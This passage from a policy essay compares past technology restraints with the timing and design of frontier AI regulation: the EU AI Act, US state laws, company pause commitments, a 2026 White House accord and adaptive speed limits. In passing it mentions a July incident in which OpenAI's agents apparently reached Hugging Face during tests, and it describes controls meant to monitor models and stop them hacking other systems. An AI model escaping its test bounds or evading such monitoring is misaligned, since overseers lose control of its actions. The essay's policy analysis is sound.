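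| Case | State of the technology | Main cost of restraint | Enforcement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A year old | Months of delay | Peer pressure, then grant conditions | 7 months, then looser rules |
| Gain-of-function research | Established | Some virus and vaccine research | Federal funding | 3 years, then a funding ban in 2026 |
| Heritable editing | CRISPR was three years old | Small, since screening usually works | National laws | Since 2015, with a serious breach in 2018 |
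| Mirror life | Not yet possible | Small if mirror molecules stay legal | Mostly voluntary | Since 2024 |
| Nuclear power in Italy | In use for over 20 years | Higher energy costs and more pollution | National law | Since 1987 |
| Biological weapons | Tested weapons | Small for countries with other weapons | Treaty without inspections | In force since 1975, with a huge secret breach |

In these cases, societies gave up less when they acted early, but their restraint did not clearly last longer. Italy's late decision has outlasted everything else in the table except the Biological Weapons Convention. Duration is also a poor measure of success. Asilomar's moratorium was short because its organisers wanted it to be, and it ended once they had rules for resuming. The Convention has lasted half a century, but one of its leading members was violating it for part of that time.

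An early attempt can also fail completely. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of nuclear materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from this failure, although the episode suggests that a new technology can briefly make radical proposals politically possible.

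Restraint seems to depend more on whether people have a substitute than on timing. Biologists in 1974 had plenty of other experiments to do, couples can screen their embryos, and Italians can import electricity. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from a handful of cases chosen partly because restraint succeeded. If it holds for AI, limits that leave companies something valuable to sell, such as a pause in training that keeps existing models in use, would be more likely to succeed.

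### How far the analogies reach

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped people restrain other technologies. Few organisations can do the work, it requires large, conspicuous equipment, and many of the scientists involved are worried. The employees' statement of July 2026, like Berg's letter, came from people at the front of a field who were warning about their own work. But Berg and his colleagues also stopped their experiments, whereas the employees asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible later.

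Asilomar had a much narrower target than a slowdown of AI would. Berg's group needed only a few sentences to describe the experiments it wanted to stop, and most of biology carried on. A general-purpose model has no separate dangerous part that a developer can leave out, since the same programming skill that helps it fix software also helps it attack software.

The biologists also knew how to resume their work. They could test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, and loosen the rules if it didn't. AI developers have no comparable test for whether a model's goals are safe, so it is unclear when a pause that waits for one would end.

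Money makes the greatest difference. NIH could enforce its rules in the 1970s because it paid for much of the research, and the United States is using its funding the same way today to restrict gain-of-function experiments. Withholding public funding would have little effect on Anthropic, which gets its money from investors and customers. Maas adds that past restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to develop, might not succeed, and earned nothing in the meantime. A half-finished mirror cell is worth very little, but each generation of AI models brings in revenue that helps pay for the next.

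In most of these cases, society could also tolerate some failures. He Jiankui's breach affected three children, and authorities still had time to punish him and tighten the law. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that most operators obey removes most of the danger. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, even a rule that worked as well as nuclear safety rules have would not be enough.

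Italy could also give up nuclear power without persuading France to do the same, because closing its own reactors spared it most of the danger they posed. A country that gives up superintelligence would still be in danger if another country built it. Stopping would therefore require nearly everyone to take part, as preventing mirror life does, but they would have to give up far more. The closest precedent for that combination is the atomic bomb in 1946, which the rival powers did not agree to give up.

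## When should rules for AI be written?

Legislators can write rules for AI before anyone knows what harm it will do, or wait until it has caused harm. They can also pass a law that takes effect only when models reach a certain level of ability, or give officials the power to stop a training run, to use only if necessary. Each approach depends on a different forecast, and European and American lawmakers have tried several of these approaches since 2021.

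### Four timings

| Timing | What legislators must know | If the danger comes sooner or in another form | If the danger never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad rules early | Which uses or products will cause harm | The rules cover the wrong things | Companies pay to comply for nothing |
| Rules after harm | How bad the first accident could be | People suffer at least one accident, perhaps an irreversible one | Almost nothing is lost |
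| Rules that start at a capability threshold | Which abilities signal danger, and how to test for them | Models become dangerous below the threshold | Some developers add safeguards they didn't need |
| Power built now but left unused | Who should hold it, and what evidence lets them use it | Officials can act within days, if they notice | The public pays for idle staff and runs the risk of abuse |

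Waiting for harm before writing rules requires little foresight, and the rules can follow quickly. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The following June, Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That harm was limited and its cause was obvious. But five months after the Hugging Face incident, Congress had not yet passed any binding safety rules for frontier models.

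A capability threshold means legislators don't have to predict when a model will be able to break into a bank's computers, but someone still has to detect when one can. The threshold also has to allow for the time it takes to respond. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, and officials need three months to test a model and reach a decision, horizons will grow by a factor of 1.8 before they decide. The threshold would then have to be set at little more than half the dangerous level.

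Regulators can respond faster when they already have the legal power to act. In March 2019 American aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, because the law already allowed them to. The AI company employees who asked in July for tools to pace AI research wanted governments to be similarly prepared. But officials may never dare to use such a power, or may use it for the wrong reasons. An administration quarrelling with a company, as the Pentagon has with Anthropic, could delay that company's models out of spite.

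### Europe's early draft

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications. A model that can write poems, software and legal letters didn't fit these categories, because it has no single intended use.

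In 2023 EU legislators added a category for general-purpose models to the AI Act, with extra duties for any that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers of those models must test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act became law in August 2024.

The EU's drafters missed the most important technology, general-purpose models, as opponents of early rules would have predicted. The mistake did little harm because the AI Act was still a bill and legislators could add rules for these models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, while the United States still has no equivalent federal law. If the EU had finished the Act in 2021, it would have had to start the legislative process again.

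The rules for high-risk uses describe the results companies must achieve and leave the details to technical standards, which were not ready in time. The lawyer Andreas Splittgerber explains in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) that the standards are supposed to give organisations a clear list of what to do. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules. Its vice-president Henna Virkkunen insisted that this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, which adds that big technology companies had lobbied for easier rules.

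The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act* page give the new timetable:

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
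| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or images of child abuse | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has only given itself more time. If she is right, companies will face the same unsuitable requirements 16 months later.

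However, the delay barely affects frontier development. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, and the amendment gave the EU's AI Office more power over some of the products built on them. The office can carry out inspections and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for continuing violations. A bigger gap for frontier AI is that the Act exempts systems developed and used only for research, so it may not cover an event like the July incident.

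### American states begin with transparency

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he considered a model's size a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

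Anthropic supported all three. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law would probably have created pointless requirements and missed the real dangers. He thought disclosure would produce the evidence for better-targeted laws later.

He now considers that evidence sufficient, because the company's Mythos Preview model proved that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks. Few others who argued for waiting have announced that the wait is over. He wants tests before release, with a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration.

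### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies complain that dozens of different state laws would be expensive to follow. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure.

In December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes as an inconsistent and costly compliance regime. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump used it to direct the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The White House then proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the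 plan by July.

The companies' complaint is fair in general but weak for frontier safety, where the states' laws are similar. Overriding these laws without a federal replacement would also commit the whole country to waiting for harm before writing rules. If one state writes a bad law, the other 49 can learn from it.

The most sweeping proposal in Congress is still the bill from Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development. In September Sanders also proposed a cabinet-level agency to police AI, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). A milder bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Democratic majority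 makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

### What companies have promised

Many companies have written their own thresholds as if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it will not release the model until certain safeguards work. If it can't make the safeguards work, it should stop development until it can.

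*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published commitments of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

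No company scored above 50% on promises to pause, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" if a model reached its highest risk level without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models. Meta's promise applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster, so it might not apply if a competitor's model could do the same. xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

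OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed themselves to take competitors' behaviour into account. Anthropic's framework let it lower its safeguards if another developer had equally dangerous models without similar safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If every company reasons this way, they can all lower their safeguards to the level of the least careful one.

SB 53 may encourage companies to write vague frameworks, because California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, though, that it is unclear what counts as a violation. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the one it actually uses. The maximum fine is also tiny for a company like Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue came to about $1 million every eight minutes.

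These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do. OpenAI stopped some of its training for 11 days in September, and Anthropic has replaced the framework that the researchers scored. But companies write commitments down partly so that outsiders can predict what they will do under pressure, and most of the commitments scored were too vague for that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks that developers agreed to set up:

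- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently.
- A committee of independent board members who receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Unlike most earlier rules, the accord covers training as well as release. But none of its four layers requires a company to stop training when a check fails, and nobody can enforce them. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wants companies to police themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

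The signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Companies that have already hired auditors will also find it harder to argue that compulsory audits are impractical.

The government is building some capacity of its own, mostly out of public view. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary federal review of frontier models. Three months later, the review's framework was still unpublished. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release it. The review could give officials useful experience, but without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether it treats companies equally.

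### Amodei's five principles

Amodei thinks voluntary measures are no longer enough. His proposals of 30 November would apply to companies that develop models at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks of a model before they begin training it, before they use it internally and before they release it. They also publish serious incidents.
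2. A government agency, or testers it has approved, examines the models. If a model poses unacceptable risks, the authorities can block its training, internal use or release.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators, with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the authorities can extend the wait.
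5. Models that reach a certain level of ability must meet safety and security standards to match. If they don't, the authorities can block their training or use.

The second and fifth principles go well beyond what Amodei asked for earlier in the year. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have let the government block only the deployment of a model. That plan would not have covered OpenAI's tests in July.

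He would write the powers into law now but have officials use them only when a model fails, which combines a capability threshold with a standing power. Congress would not have to predict when dangerous abilities will appear, but it would have to decide who judges a model and how a company can appeal. Either Congress or the regulator would also have to match each level of ability with a set of safeguards. Setting the levels too low would delay companies unnecessarily, but if the levels were too high, officials could still use the general power to block unacceptable risks.

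thezvi supports most of this but doubts that it has enough force. A company that wants to mislead the authorities could write a risk report that meets every formal requirement, and the leading developers already test their models, so compulsory tests will change little unless failing one has consequences. Principles two and five are supposed to supply those consequences. They would depend on officials who were willing to tell one of the world's most valuable companies to stop.

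### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks thinks the whole programme serves Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Last August he called federal testing before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects such testing to delay models while China gets ahead.

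He prefers product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue the company that made it. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) also favors this, because the cost of liability, unlike the fixed cost of an audit, grows with the harm a product does. In a post quoted there, Sacks adds that METR is not independent because it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

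Sacks's strongest complaint is about start-ups. In October he asked whether 10^25 operations still marks the frontier, since the Anthropic bill would use that threshold and could eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the speeds developers usually achieve, a training run of that size would take 10,000 H100 chips about a month. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs around $21 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise.

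Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, so a compute threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same abilities. Raising it to follow the frontier would spare small companies but exempt more of these models. To limit the burden on small companies, SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but this means those duties also don't apply to a small company that builds something dangerous.

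Liability is a weaker alternative than Sacks suggests. It works only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay. No lawsuit could compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control over AI, and if a developer worth $50 billion does $500 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses. Anthropic, with a market value of around $2 trillion, could pay for a very bad cyberattack, so the threat of lawsuits probably does make it more careful.

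Sacks and Amodei do not have to choose between regulation and liability. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed every safety rule. Europe will soon have both regulation and stricter liability. Its new liability rules, which make it easier to sue over defective software, apply from 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

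A company that wanted to capture its regulator would normally ask for one federal law that overrides state laws and limits lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions, and wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. His position is evidence against the theory that his warnings are only a commercial tactic, though the rules could still favour Anthropic whatever he intends.

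Legislators could reduce that advantage without giving up on safety. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators, which would address the complaint about METR. Legislators could also set the regulator a deadline, after which a developer may go ahead unless officials have objected. This would shorten the queue Sacks describes, but some models would get through because the testers ran out of time.

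### A speed limit that adapts

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask what a regulator should do when a company knows more about its technology than the regulator does. In their model, people learn both by developing or using the technology more, which risks irreversible harm, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

The company is also more willing to gamble than society is, because it takes a larger share of the gains than of the losses. The regulator knows that this difference exists, but not how big it is or what the company has discovered.

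They propose an adaptive speed limit, which works as follows:

1. The regulator works out how far it would develop the technology at this point if it were in charge, given everything it knows.
2. That level becomes the cap. The company may go up to it without paying any tax or penalty, but may not exceed it.
3. As time passes and development continues, the regulator learns more and sets the next cap accordingly. Bad news keeps the cap where it is, and good news lets it rise faster.

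An example shows why this gives a guarantee. Suppose society gains 10 from the next step in development if the technology is safe and loses 30 if it is dangerous. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance of danger, so the step is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2, on average. This is positive, so the regulator raises the cap to allow the step. The company would also gain 10 if the technology is safe, but it would lose only 5 if the technology is dangerous.

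The company will therefore go ahead unless it thinks the chance of danger is above 67%. Society would want to stop at 25%. So whenever the company holds back, society is better off for it. The result depends on what the company knows:

- If it knows no more than the regulator, it takes the step, and society gets 2 on average.
- If it has a perfect test, it takes the step four times out of five and stops when the technology is dangerous. Society gets 8 on average.
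- If it has a weak test, so that half the time it finds no danger and half the time it finds a 40% chance, it goes ahead either way. Society gets 10 in one case and −6 in the other, which again averages 2.

Society never gets less than 2 on average, the amount it would get if the regulator made every decision itself. No other policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. A tax might do better in some cases, but it could discourage a company that has found good evidence of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the guarantee holds over many periods and however the company learns, as long as the company is at least as willing to take risks as society is.

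They also prove that, when the number of possible technology levels is limited, this is the only policy that a regulator is guaranteed never to have a reason to abandon later. That matters for democracies, because one legislature can't bind the next.

The guarantee protects against the company keeping secrets, but not against the regulator's own mistakes. If the true chance of danger in the example is 50%, the regulator's cap allows a step that leaves society worse off by 10 on average. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure how far development has gone, enforce the cap and act in the public interest, and a captured regulator would set the wrong cap. The model has only one company, so no foreign competitor can overtake it while it waits.

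Amodei's proposals resemble this policy more than a pause. A waiting period that officials can extend and a safety standard that companies must meet before going further are both speed limits that respond to evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not endorse stopping now, however. They judge that the 2023 letter now looks premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and researchers had learned a lot from building them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, they also thought that governments might still be some distance from needing to act.

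### Expiry dates

Legislators who doubt their own forecast can add a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless they renew it. The clause reduces the harm from a rule that proves pointless and forces a new debate when people know more, so legislators can act now and still keep some of the benefit of waiting.

When a law has an expiry date, new evidence doesn't always decide whether it is renewed. Congress let its ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but repeatedly renewed surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act that were due to end in 2005. In both cases politics probably mattered more than new evidence.

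AI also changes so quickly that an initially sensible rule could be badly out of date well before it expired, so the regulator would need to be able to revise thresholds in the meantime.

If legislators do nothing when a pause expires, training resumes even if nobody has shown that it is safe. A law could instead let officials extend the pause, but only if they publish their evidence. A justified pause could then continue through a deadlock in Congress, while a mistaken one would still expire. Expiry dates suit detailed rules about particular models better than incident-reporting requirements or inspection powers, which remain useful whether or not the forecasts prove right.

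### What each view of infancy implies

Someone who thinks AI is still too young for anyone to know its dangers has a good reason to oppose a detailed law like the EU's rules for high-risk uses, but not to oppose all action. The less people know about a danger, the more they need incident reports and trained inspectors to gather the knowledge that waiting is supposed to bring. Neither requires guessing what form the danger will take.

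For people who think a technology is easiest to restrain while it is young, the argument for acting soon is mainly about power and money. They should want thresholds and the authority to block training written into law before companies owe their suppliers even more, although the limits might not affect anyone yet. Collingridge's dilemma is less of an obstacle to this kind of law than to a ban, because legislators can set the procedure first and the limits later.

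The view that capabilities should wait for safety research implies the earliest rules. If frontier models are already powerful and nobody can reliably check their goals, a threshold that takes effect in two years is too late. As of December 2026, the evidence fits this view best, but only for frontier development. For most everyday uses of AI, where mistakes are limited and correctable, existing law and liability may be enough until particular harms appear.

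A single general AI law is therefore likely to be too early for some purposes and too late for others. The EU, for example, had to postpone its rules on hiring software while its rules for frontier models went ahead. In the United States, Congress could pass a narrow law on frontier models without first deciding how to regulate other kinds of AI.
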